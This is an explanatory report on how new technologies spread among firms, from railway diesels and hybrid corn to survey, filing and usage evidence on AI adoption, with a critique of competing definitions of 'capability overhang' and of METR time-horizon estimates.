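# Organisational Inertia and Forcing Events in the Spread of New Technology: The Case of AI in Firms

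## How new technology spreads from firm to firm

Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time among those who could use it. It is usually slow, which is odd when the technology plainly works and any firm with the money can buy it. According to Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, it took about fifteen years for every major American railway to begin using the diesel locomotive. Centralised traffic control, which lets one dispatcher work the signals and switches over a long stretch of line, took about twenty-five years. Car retarders, the trackside brakes that slow freight cars in a sorting yard, took thirty.

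Those railways were incumbents, or firms already established in a market. An incumbent has customers, systems that do the job, and staff who know how to run them. The delay matters most with a general purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and AI is the current candidate.

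### The S-shaped curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a new technology usually follows a stretched S over time, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. Hall's survey *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) gives the curve for electric motors in American manufacturing. They supplied about 4 per cent of the horsepower in 1898, and the share climbed steadily until it flattened out near 90 per cent around 1940. The speed of adoption varies widely between technologies. Clothes washers took more than forty years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while video recorders took fewer than ten.

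Economists have two standard explanations for the S. One is the contact model, also known as the epidemic model, in which firms learn about a technology from firms that already use it. Let P be the share of firms using it. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings a user together with a non-user is proportional to P × (1 − P). Let n stand for how often such meetings happen and how often they persuade. Then the share of users grows at the rate

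dP/dt = nP(1 − P)

and the solution is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S. With n equal to 1 per year, the share grows by about one percentage point a year when 1 per cent of firms are users, by twenty-five points when half are, and by nine points when 90 per cent are. Early on there are too few users to spread the news, and late on there are too few firms left to hear it.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a model of this kind on twelve innovations in four industries (coal, steel, brewing and railways). In the model, a firm is more likely to adopt a technology when more of its rivals have adopted it and when it is more profitable, and less likely when it requires a larger investment. Within an industry, profitability and size of investment explained almost all the variation in how fast innovations spread. The small sample weakens this result, since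 the later version of the equation has six fitted parameters for only twelve innovations.

Mansfield estimated that, at the same profitability and size of investment, an innovation took fourteen years longer to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of major firms in railways than in brewing. The differences between railways, coal and steel were small enough to be due to chance. He suggested conservative management, weak finances and the attitude of railway labour as possible reasons for the slower spread in railways, but tested none of them. An explanation based on organisational inertia, a firm's tendency to keep its structure and ways of working when its surroundings change, has to account for differences like the one between railways and brewing, which remain after allowing for profitability and investment size.

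However, railways that led on one innovation often followed on the next, so there was no fixed group of laggards. The largest railways were also often first in a very small sample of ten major railway innovations: the four largest systems carried about 32 per cent of the freight traffic and were first with 65 per cent of the innovations.

The contact model has an obvious weakness. In its pure form, it assumes that firms have not adopted a technology only because they have not heard of it, or have not yet heard about it from anyone convincing. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls starting his own early work from the opposite assumption, that every firm has full information and maximises its profit. The economist must then explain why some firms still wait.

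His answer was the threshold model, in which each firm adopts a technology once its own benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit varies because firms differ in size, in the work they do and in the equipment they already own. If the cost falls over time, and most firms have middling benefits with a few at either extreme, adoption starts with the few that gain most, speeds up as the cost falls below the benefit to firms in the middle, and slows when only those that gain least remain. Adoption again follows an S-curve, even if every firm is fully informed.

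The adoption curve alone therefore does little to show whether the threshold model or the contact model is right. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, proposes testing them by how heavily the average adopter uses the technology. Under the threshold model, the heaviest users adopt first, so average use falls as lighter users join. Under the contact model, the adopters at any moment are a random sample, so average use stays flat. If a technology's value to each owner grows with the number of other owners, as with the fax machine, the threshold model predicts that average use will rise and later fall. If this effect is strong enough, a tiny change in price can make adoption jump from a low level to a high one.

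American fax data fit this fairly well: the number of machines rose sharply around 1987, and pages per machine rose and then dropped. But Cabral points out that cheaper machines probably meant that fewer people shared each one. Pages per person may therefore never have fallen, in which case the contact model fits just as well. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, instead derives the different patterns of acceleration that contagion, social influence and social learning each produce in the curve.

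### Hybrid corn

The study that brought economists into the subject was about maize. Hybrid corn is a cross between specially inbred parent lines, and it yields roughly 15 to 20 per cent more than the older open-pollinated seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to know why some American states took it up so much earlier and faster than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each of 31 states, and again in 132 smaller districts:

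P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off, b is the slope, or speed, and a fixes the curve's position in time. Griliches defined an area's origin as the date at which it reached 10 per cent of its ceiling. Iowa had an origin of about 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 per cent, while Georgia had an origin of 1948, a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80 per cent. Iowa's farmers went from 10 to 90 per cent of their ceiling in about four years. Georgia's slope implies that the same rise, relative to its lower ceiling, would take nearly nine years.

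Griliches showed that most of the twelve-year gap between the two origins came from the supply of hybrid seed rather than from southern farmers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, to suit its season, pests and diseases, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit, in districts densely planted with corn. The business therefore began in the Corn Belt, although the key invention came from Connecticut. Public research stations also mattered. Those in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early, and the north got hybrids sooner than its corn acreage alone would suggest. It is therefore worth checking whether a suitable version was on sale before blaming a late adopter.

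Once good seed was available, farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. A 20 per cent gain adds more bushels on a rich field than on a poor one, and a farmer with more acres of corn gains more in total. Two measures, the pre-hybrid yield and the average corn acreage per farm, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed among the states. They also explained much of the variation in the share of acreage at which adoption levelled off. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, that share was 30 to 60 per cent, because hybrid seed was not profitable on the worse land.

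Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, thought slow adopters were largely being sensible. He predicted that wherever farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, a closer look would find the profit smaller than it appeared. This prediction is hard to refute, since any apparent missed profit can be attributed to an unmeasured cost. It also fits poorly with his own figures for Kansas. He put the return on the extra cost of hybrid seed there at between 300 and 1,000 per cent, yet the slope of his adoption curve for the state implies that adoption took nearly ten years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. He attributed the delay to uncertainty, because farmers doubted the seed and a smaller gain takes longer to detect amid normal variation in harvests.

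Sociologists had explained late adoption by education and status, and Griliches's regional data could barely separate their explanation from his, because poor corn land and poor farmers tended to go together. The western plains were an exception, with poor corn land but not especially poor people, and uptake there was slow. The government's crop statisticians had also smoothed some of the raw figures. Griliches paraphrased their instructions as "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data", though after reading the correspondence he judged the effect minor. David's more basic complaint is that the study has no model of how a single farmer chooses, so it explains why Iowa adopted earlier than Georgia but not why one Iowa farmer adopted earlier than a neighbour.

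### Five firms and a falling price

An invented example shows how thresholds work for a single firm. Five firms can each rent the same software. The price is 100 in year 1, 80 in year 2, 60 in year 3, 40 in year 4, and 20 from year 5. Each firm adopts in the first year in which its yearly benefit exceeds the price. Suppose that from year 3 an outside change costs every non-user 25 a year. The cost might come from a fine, lost customers, or a workload that has become more expensive to handle the old way. A firm then adopts when its benefit plus the 25 exceeds the price.

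| Firm | Yearly benefit | Adopts without the penalty | Adopts with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| B | 65 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| C | 55 | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| D | 45 | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| E | 10 | Never | Year 5 |

Without the penalty, the number of users each year is 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, a rough S-curve that levels off at four of the five firms. With the penalty, it is 0, 1, 4, 4, 5. Three firms adopt in year 3, just as the penalty arrives. B would have adopted that year anyway, and C and D would have adopted a year later, though an observer might credit the penalty with all three adoptions. Only E would never have adopted without the penalty, and it adopts two years after the penalty arrives.

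The penalty can differ between firms. If it costs E 60 a year and the others nothing, E adopts in year 3, ahead of C and D, although they would gain far more from the software itself. A forcing event is an outside change that, within a limited time, makes not adopting cost more than adopting. As the example shows, it can change the order in which firms adopt. It has much less effect in the pure contact model, where late adopters are late because they have not yet heard about the technology.

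The example is simplified, because its firms rent by the year and can stop whenever they like, whereas most of the cost of a real adoption comes at the start and cannot be recovered. Hall points out that a firm chooses between adopting now and deferring the decision, rather than between adopting and not adopting, so it may sensibly wait even when the benefit already exceeds the cost. The discussion below covers what sets each firm's threshold and what can shift it.

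### Adoption and depth of use

Adoption here means a firm's first regular use of a technology in any part of its work, and depth of use means how far the firm has built the technology into its core processes. A firm can adopt a technology years before it uses it deeply. Almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed the first time. Most tried it on a small part of their land, and first trials became larger only very late in the process. Griliches's curves are measured in acres, so they combine planting by new adopters with expansion by farmers who already used the seed.

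Mansfield distinguished when a railway first adopted diesel locomotives from how quickly it then converted its stock. He took a random sample of thirty large railways and counted the years each needed to go from 10 to 90 per cent diesel. The average was nine, but six railways took only three or four years and three took fourteen or more. Firms that start late tend to convert faster once they begin, and Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports the same pattern for other technologies and for whole countries. A late adopter may therefore be less far behind than its starting date suggests, and an early adopter may still have only one diesel.

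Unlike corn or locomotives, software can come into use at a firm without the firm deciding to adopt it. A clerk can open an AI chatbot in a browser without asking anyone. The firm has adopted the technology only when it becomes a regular part of how the firm does some piece of its work. One company may have hundreds of staff drafting letters with a chatbot but no process that depends on one, while another may run AI in a single department and have most of its people never use it. Surveys of workers and surveys of firms can therefore give very different figures for the same economy in the same month.

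## How many firms use AI, and how deeply

At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms used AI. About 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in their jobs. About 78 per cent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares the three surveys that produced these figures. Firms can look slow or quick to adopt AI depending on which figure is quoted.

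### The Census survey

The 18 per cent comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses of every size. Each business receives the questionnaire once every twelve weeks for a year, and the Bureau publishes results every two weeks. The questionnaire asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions", and whether it expects to within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, or about 117,000 responses. Such a low rate could bias the result if AI users were more likely to reply, but most of the questions are about revenue, prices and staffing, which gives AI users no special reason to respond.

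The latest figure for the share of firms using AI is 25.0 per cent, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December *Fortune* article citing a Goldman Sachs note that draws on the Census data. A larger share, 28.2 per cent, expect to be using AI within six months. Firms have lately been too cautious in these forecasts, as the actual share was 2.3 points above what they had predicted six months earlier.

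Older figures from the same survey are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to leave out minor uses such as drafting emails. Goldschlag, writing for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, gives 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 and 10 per cent in September 2025 on that wording. In November 2025 the Bureau switched to "any of its business functions", and the share was 17.3 per cent. Most of that jump reflects the new question, so a chart running from 4.6 to 25.0 per cent would greatly exaggerate the growth. On the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 to 25.0 per cent in about a year.

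The old question was a rough measure of depth, and the gap between the answers to the old and new questions shows roughly how many firms use AI only outside production. Allen calculated this gap by industry. In manufacturing, the new wording raised the share of firms reporting AI use by 7.5 points, or 159 per cent, which implies a rise from under 5 per cent to about 12. Roughly three in five of the manufacturers that use AI therefore use it only for something other than making things. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, the share rose by 10.6 points to about 33 per cent, so only about a third of the firms using AI did not use it to provide their services. A little of each rise will be real growth between the two surveys.

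Large firms use AI more than small ones. In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent of U.S. firms used AI, but the share was 32 per cent among firms with 100 to 249 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20 per cent among those with four or fewer. Use varies even more by sector. The share was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14 per cent in retail. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) puts it below 10 per cent in construction, transport and hospitality. Lichtenberg reports that the share among computing and publishing firms had passed 60 per cent by December.

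Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that only 2 per cent had cut jobs because of it. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the NC Department of Commerce's analysis of the same survey, reports that most users in the state had made no operational change to support AI. The few that had mostly wrote new workflows or trained staff. New workflows and training are complementary investments, meaning the new processes, skills, data and systems that a technology needs before it yields a return.

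The Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI why they had none. The most common reason was that AI did not apply to their business, and about a fifth said they did not know enough about what it could do. These answers give some support to both explanations of the S-curve. Firms that see no use for AI are below their threshold, and firms that know too little about it fit the contact model. But the two groups are hard to separate, because a firm that knows little about AI may also conclude that it does not apply.

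### Why the totals differ

Imagine an economy with nine firms of ten workers each and one firm of 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 91 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it, and 30 per cent of workers use it themselves.

Allen notes that 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but provide only 27 per cent of jobs, while the 0.9 per cent with at least 250 employees provide 56 per cent. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, so its figure mostly describes small businesses. The 78 per cent figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. The 41 per cent figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which samples individuals. Allen concludes that these differences in what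 is counted and who is sampled probably explain most of the gap between the figures.

Weighting explains less of the gap than that, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights the Census answers by employment, and the share rises only from 18 to 32 per cent, so other differences must account for much of the remaining gap to 78 per cent. Allen suggests several. Firms may still read the Census question as asking about substantial use, while executives count lighter uses. The person who fills in the Census form may not know what colleagues do, and 10 or 11 per cent answer "do not know". Senior leaders may also feel some pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

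The evidence on workers also suggests that Census respondents miss some use. Firms whose staff use AI for work tasks account for 41 per cent of employment in the Census survey, while 41 per cent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey use generative AI at work. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI and almost nobody elsewhere does. Unless individuals overstate their own use, many firms probably have staff who use AI without the respondent knowing. Allen doubts that such unsanctioned use still explains much, because executives report such high adoption. But their answers show little about what a different person filling in the Census form knows.

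The 41 per cent also includes many light users. Only 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, the largest group, 35 per cent, reported using AI themselves for an hour a week or less.

Payment records don't depend on who answers a survey. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a small business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. This measure misses the use of free tools and includes firms that paid once and cancelled. Businesses in the 2025 cohort reached a 10 per cent adoption rate within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years. The gap is weaker evidence that incumbents are slow than it looks, because the older businesses spent about their first three years without ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

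### Depth of use in company filings

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure depth directly. They used the annual reports that large listed American companies must file with the securities regulator, in which the law forbids materially false statements. Companies therefore have less freedom to exaggerate than in a press release. The researchers pulled out every paragraph containing a term from a list of AI keywords, and gave these paragraphs to a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score on a five-point scale:

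- 1: no sign of current use, including filings that mention AI only as a risk or as something competitors do
- 2: the firm is exploring AI or building the capacity to use it
- 3: AI is in specific products or processes, but the filing does not stress financial effects
- 4: AI is in production, and the firm expects savings or revenue from it
- 5: AI is central to strategy and financial performance, and embedded across the business

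There are 4,463 scores, covering 510 firms from 2016 to 2025. The researchers checked scores by hand and compared industry averages with two outside measures. The averages had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey over 2023 and 2024, and of 0.87 with 2025 payment data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards. The scores therefore rank industries in roughly the same order as the other measures do. This agreement is weaker evidence that any single firm's score is right, or that the line between a 3 and a 4 is in the right place.

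In 2025, 11 per cent of firms scored 5, 10 per cent scored 4 and 18 per cent scored 1. In 2022, 5 per cent scored 4 or 5. Technology firms make up about two thirds of those scoring 5. According to the study's sector breakdown, about 62 per cent of technology firms scored 4 or 5, compared with about 13 per cent of the other firms in the index.

Filings are an imperfect guide to what a firm does. Apple scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it sells phones with AI features built in. Chipotle, the restaurant chain, scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether it dropped an AI project or only stopped mentioning it. A company's score also depends on whether it writes about money. Fiserv, a payments company, named customer service, analytics and fraud prevention among its uses of AI and scored 3. FedEx was still testing some of its AI, but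 it tied the technology to a cost-cutting programme and scored 4. If staff use a chatbot on their own initiative, that may not appear in a filing.

### What happens after a firm buys

Account records show use that filings and surveys miss. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. They measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model generates. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so these existing customers supplied about half the total growth.

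Use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at once, regardless of when they had bought the product. If firms deepened their use mainly by learning from their own experience, those who bought at different times should have accelerated at different times. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly. Better models are an obvious candidate, though the records cannot confirm it. Longer answers may also account for part of the growth, since they raise the token count even if a firm works as before.

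Larger companies were more likely to buy the product, much as the largest American railways were often first with an innovation. Listed companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt. But use per employee was lower in larger firms because a smaller share of their staff used the product at all. The number of messages per active user hardly varied with firm size.

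More than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text with it, and nearly half did technical digital work. Very little of the output came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chatterji and colleagues did not observe whether any firm had changed its routines. The records also leave out other vendors' products, personal accounts and the API, which lets firms build a model into their own software. Leaving out the API matters most for measuring depth, because a firm that runs its claims process on a model would probably use the API to do so. Vendor records are therefore better evidence of how much staff use a chatbot than of whether the business depends on one.

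### Are regulated sectors behind?

Finance is heavily regulated, but its firms are more likely than average to use AI. According to Census figures, 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, against 19.8 per cent of all firms. Finance also had the highest share of workers using generative AI among the large industries that Allen compared, at 63 per cent in November 2025. Health care, also heavily regulated, is about level with the average: about 20 per cent of its businesses used AI in the winter of 2025 to 2026, against 18 per cent nationally. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the sector estimates at between 1 and 3 points, so the health care gap could be sampling noise, but finance's lead is too large for that.

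Depth looks different in the filings. The table shows the percentage of firms at each score in 2025 for nine of the industry groups that Yu and colleagues examined.

| Industry group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| Health care equipment and services | 6 | 11 | 51 | 26 | 6 |
| Diversified financials | 2 | 7 | 61 | 22 | 7 |
| Insurance | 4 | 26 | 61 | 9 | 0 |
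| Banks | 8 | 0 | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Retailing | 24 | 12 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Capital goods | 24 | 18 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
| Energy | 55 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Utilities | 48 | 13 | 35 | 3 | 0 |

About 85 per cent of banks score 3 and none scores 5. Nearly every bank uses AI in some product or process, but almost none describes it as a source of profit. Retailers vary more, with a quarter showing no sign of using AI and a few using it deeply. Supervision and liability may keep banks in the middle.

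The bank figure is fragile, however, because the group has only about thirteen members. Yu and colleagues class two other large banks, BNY (which scores 5) and Capital One (which scores 4), as diversified financials. Moving both into the bank group would raise the share of banks at 4 or 5 from one in thirteen to three in fifteen, which is above the figure for retailing. The scale may also understate banks' use of AI, because a bank that uses AI widely to catch fraud but puts no figure on the savings would probably score 3.

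Health care companies score higher, with 31 per cent at 4 or 5. That is far above the share in capital goods, the group that includes makers of machinery and aircraft. But many of the health care companies provide no care. Align Technology, which scores 5, makes clear dental aligners, and Cigna and Centene, which score 4, are health insurers. The Census figure of about 20 per cent is a better guide to doctors' practices, but it measures only adoption.

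Utilities lag, with 48 per cent showing no sign of AI use and none scoring 5. Regulation is only one possible reason. Energy companies look much the same, and so do producers of materials such as chemicals and metals, 37 per cent of which score 1. All these industries rely on heavy physical equipment, and Chatterji and colleagues found that listed companies with more property and equipment per employee were generally less likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Finance leads on adoption, health care is about average and utilities trail, so regulation alone does not predict how soon a firm starts to use AI.

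### What "slow" can mean

Measured by the share of firms or workers using it, AI has spread fast by historical standards. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed American adults who used a computer at work took thirteen years to rise from 25 to 50 per cent, between 1984 and 1997. The share of workers using generative AI rose by about ten percentage points in the year to November 2025. The first industrial robot went into a factory in 1961, and sixty years later 12 per cent of American manufacturing plants had robots. These comparisons somewhat favour AI, since a chatbot needs no new equipment and a worker who has tried one briefly may count as a user. The smallest firms are a partial exception, as Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees.

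Adoption can also be slow in the sense that firms use the technology shallowly, and this description fits AI better. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, found that nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. The sample leans heavily towards large companies, more than a third of them with revenues of at least a billion dollars, so the figure does not describe a typical firm. Among organisations using AI, 44 per cent had begun to scale it across the business, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Large companies were moving faster with AI agents, systems that use tools and take several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. The share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent among large companies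 and stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones.

The third possibility is that use has little effect on results. In the McKinsey survey, 80 per cent of respondents who used AI at work believed it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to it and called its effect significant. These are estimates by people at every level, many of whom probably could not measure the effect on profit. Yu and colleagues, using audited accounts, found no gain in revenue per employee at any level of adoption. Profit margins were higher among the most deeply integrated firms, after a dip at earlier stages, but this is a correlation, and outside the technology sector it is based on nineteen cases.

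Delays in adopting AI and delays in extending its use need different explanations. A small builder may not have started using AI because it has not heard of a use for it, or because there is none. Neither reason fits a bank that already uses AI in its fraud department but has gone no further. Its delay must come from an obstacle that arises after adoption, such as the cost of reorganising work around AI or the risk of being held responsible for AI's mistakes.

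## Technological overhang: the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it

Technological overhang is the gap between what an available technology can do and what people do with it. A bank that uses AI only in its fraud department, for example, leaves some of the technology's capabilities unused. Writers on AI have used the term for at least four different gaps, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the others.

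### Spare computers and undiscovered abilities

The oldest sense of "overhang" concerns hardware. In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined that the software for human-level AI proves very hard to write while computers keep getting cheaper. By the time somebody writes it, there would be a "computing overhang", a large stock of cheap machines ready to run it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called this "hardware overhang" in discussing how quickly machines might go from human ability to something far beyond it. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, explains why this might matter. Once one powerful system existed, there would probably be a great many, because the computers to run the copies would already be there. If the software arrived while hardware was still expensive, the first such systems would be rare.

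This is a claim about software that does not yet exist, and it does not involve the habits of firms. Some forecasters now use the phrase differently, to mean how much developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training runs.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, meant something else by "capability overhang" in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that everyone would find out together over the following years. It followed that nobody knew all its possible misuses either. Nobody can measure this kind of gap, because nobody can count undiscovered abilities. It affects the developer as much as the customer, and a firm can narrow it by experimenting, without reorganising.

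### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

In business, the phrase now usually has the meaning OpenAI gave it in January 2026. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), an OpenAI essay from the same month, instead defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. A firm can close the gap in use without closing the gap in value. In McKinsey's survey, far more respondents reported using AI than reported any profit from it.

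OpenAI measured use by counting reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same tools, OpenAI compared the user at the 95th percentile with the median user. The heavy user consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message. If both ratios describe the same people, heavy users must send more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee consumed fifteen times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

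The sevenfold figure measures the spread among users, not the distance between users and the model's limits. If every subscriber used ten times as much reasoning, they would all be closer to the limit, but the ratio would still be seven. It would also stay at seven if OpenAI released a model twice as capable and nobody changed their habits, even though the gap between tool and user would widen. The ratio would even fall if the heaviest users lost interest. OpenAI concedes part of this in a footnote, calling the comparison an imperfect proxy that does not capture the true ceiling. The document opens with outside estimates of how long a task AI can complete but does not use them to measure the gap.

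Reasoning tokens also measure how much processing the model does, and a subscriber who wants help with recipes and letters may have no use for seven times as much. The comparison between countries is also hard to interpret. Leading countries used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as lagging ones, yet the highest averages came from Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer economies. OpenAI's notes on method suggest this is because twenty dollars a month is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so the people who pay it are probably unusually keen.

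A simpler statistic in the same document is better evidence that AI's abilities are going unused. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19 per cent have never tried data analysis, 14 per cent have never used a reasoning model and 12 per cent have never used search. Some will have jobs that don't require data analysis, but it is harder to believe that 12 per cent never need to look anything up.

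OpenAI has a commercial interest in this gap. Its document promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, as the way to close it, and the essay argues that AI's usefulness scales directly with computing power, which OpenAI sells. On the company's own measure, a customer closes the gap by using more of the product. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo, were both arguing that users rather than models were the bottleneck, while OpenAI was reportedly considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month. The gap may still be real, but the vendors' interest may help to explain why neither of OpenAI's definitions subtracts what it costs a customer to change.

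### METR's time horizons

Any claim about an overhang needs an estimate of what AI can do, and the one that most writers use comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. The difficulty of a task is the time that a person needs for it. METR then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

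p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, put the best models at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

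A 50% success rate is a low standard for most businesses. If k were 1, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly 7 hours, 90% on tasks of 3 hours, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 27-hour figure may matter to a firm that can easily check and discard bad work, while the 16-minute figure may matter more to a firm whose errors reach customers.

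The trend in time horizons is more secure than any single estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because METR had few long tasks left that could tell strong models apart. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could, by itself, cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, with a range of 0 to 60 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Applied to 27 hours, that factor gives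 a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

Time horizons also measure AI progress unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

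### Anthropic's deployment overhang

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) introduced a further sense of overhang, the "deployment overhang", in which AI agents work with less independence than they could handle. This sense concerns supervision, so a firm could run agents all day and still have a large deployment overhang if its staff approve every step.

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that existing models could already do more than users let them. This inference is weak, since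 users switch to new models at different times and Anthropic plots a seven-day average, either of which would blur a jump.

The company's figures on experience are more persuasive. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Some of that rise may come from people adjusting the default settings, and those who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching and stepping in.

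Anthropic then compares the 42 minutes to which the longest turns had fallen with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", and a footnote adds that it does not attempt to reason across them, but a few sentences later it concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle. This is inconsistent, and the arithmetic does not obviously support the conclusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs, and that agents typically work several times faster than people. Five hours is about seven times 42 minutes, so if agents are about seven times as fast as people, the longest turns in Claude Code are already tasks that would take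 a person five hours, and users at that extreme have no overhang left to use.

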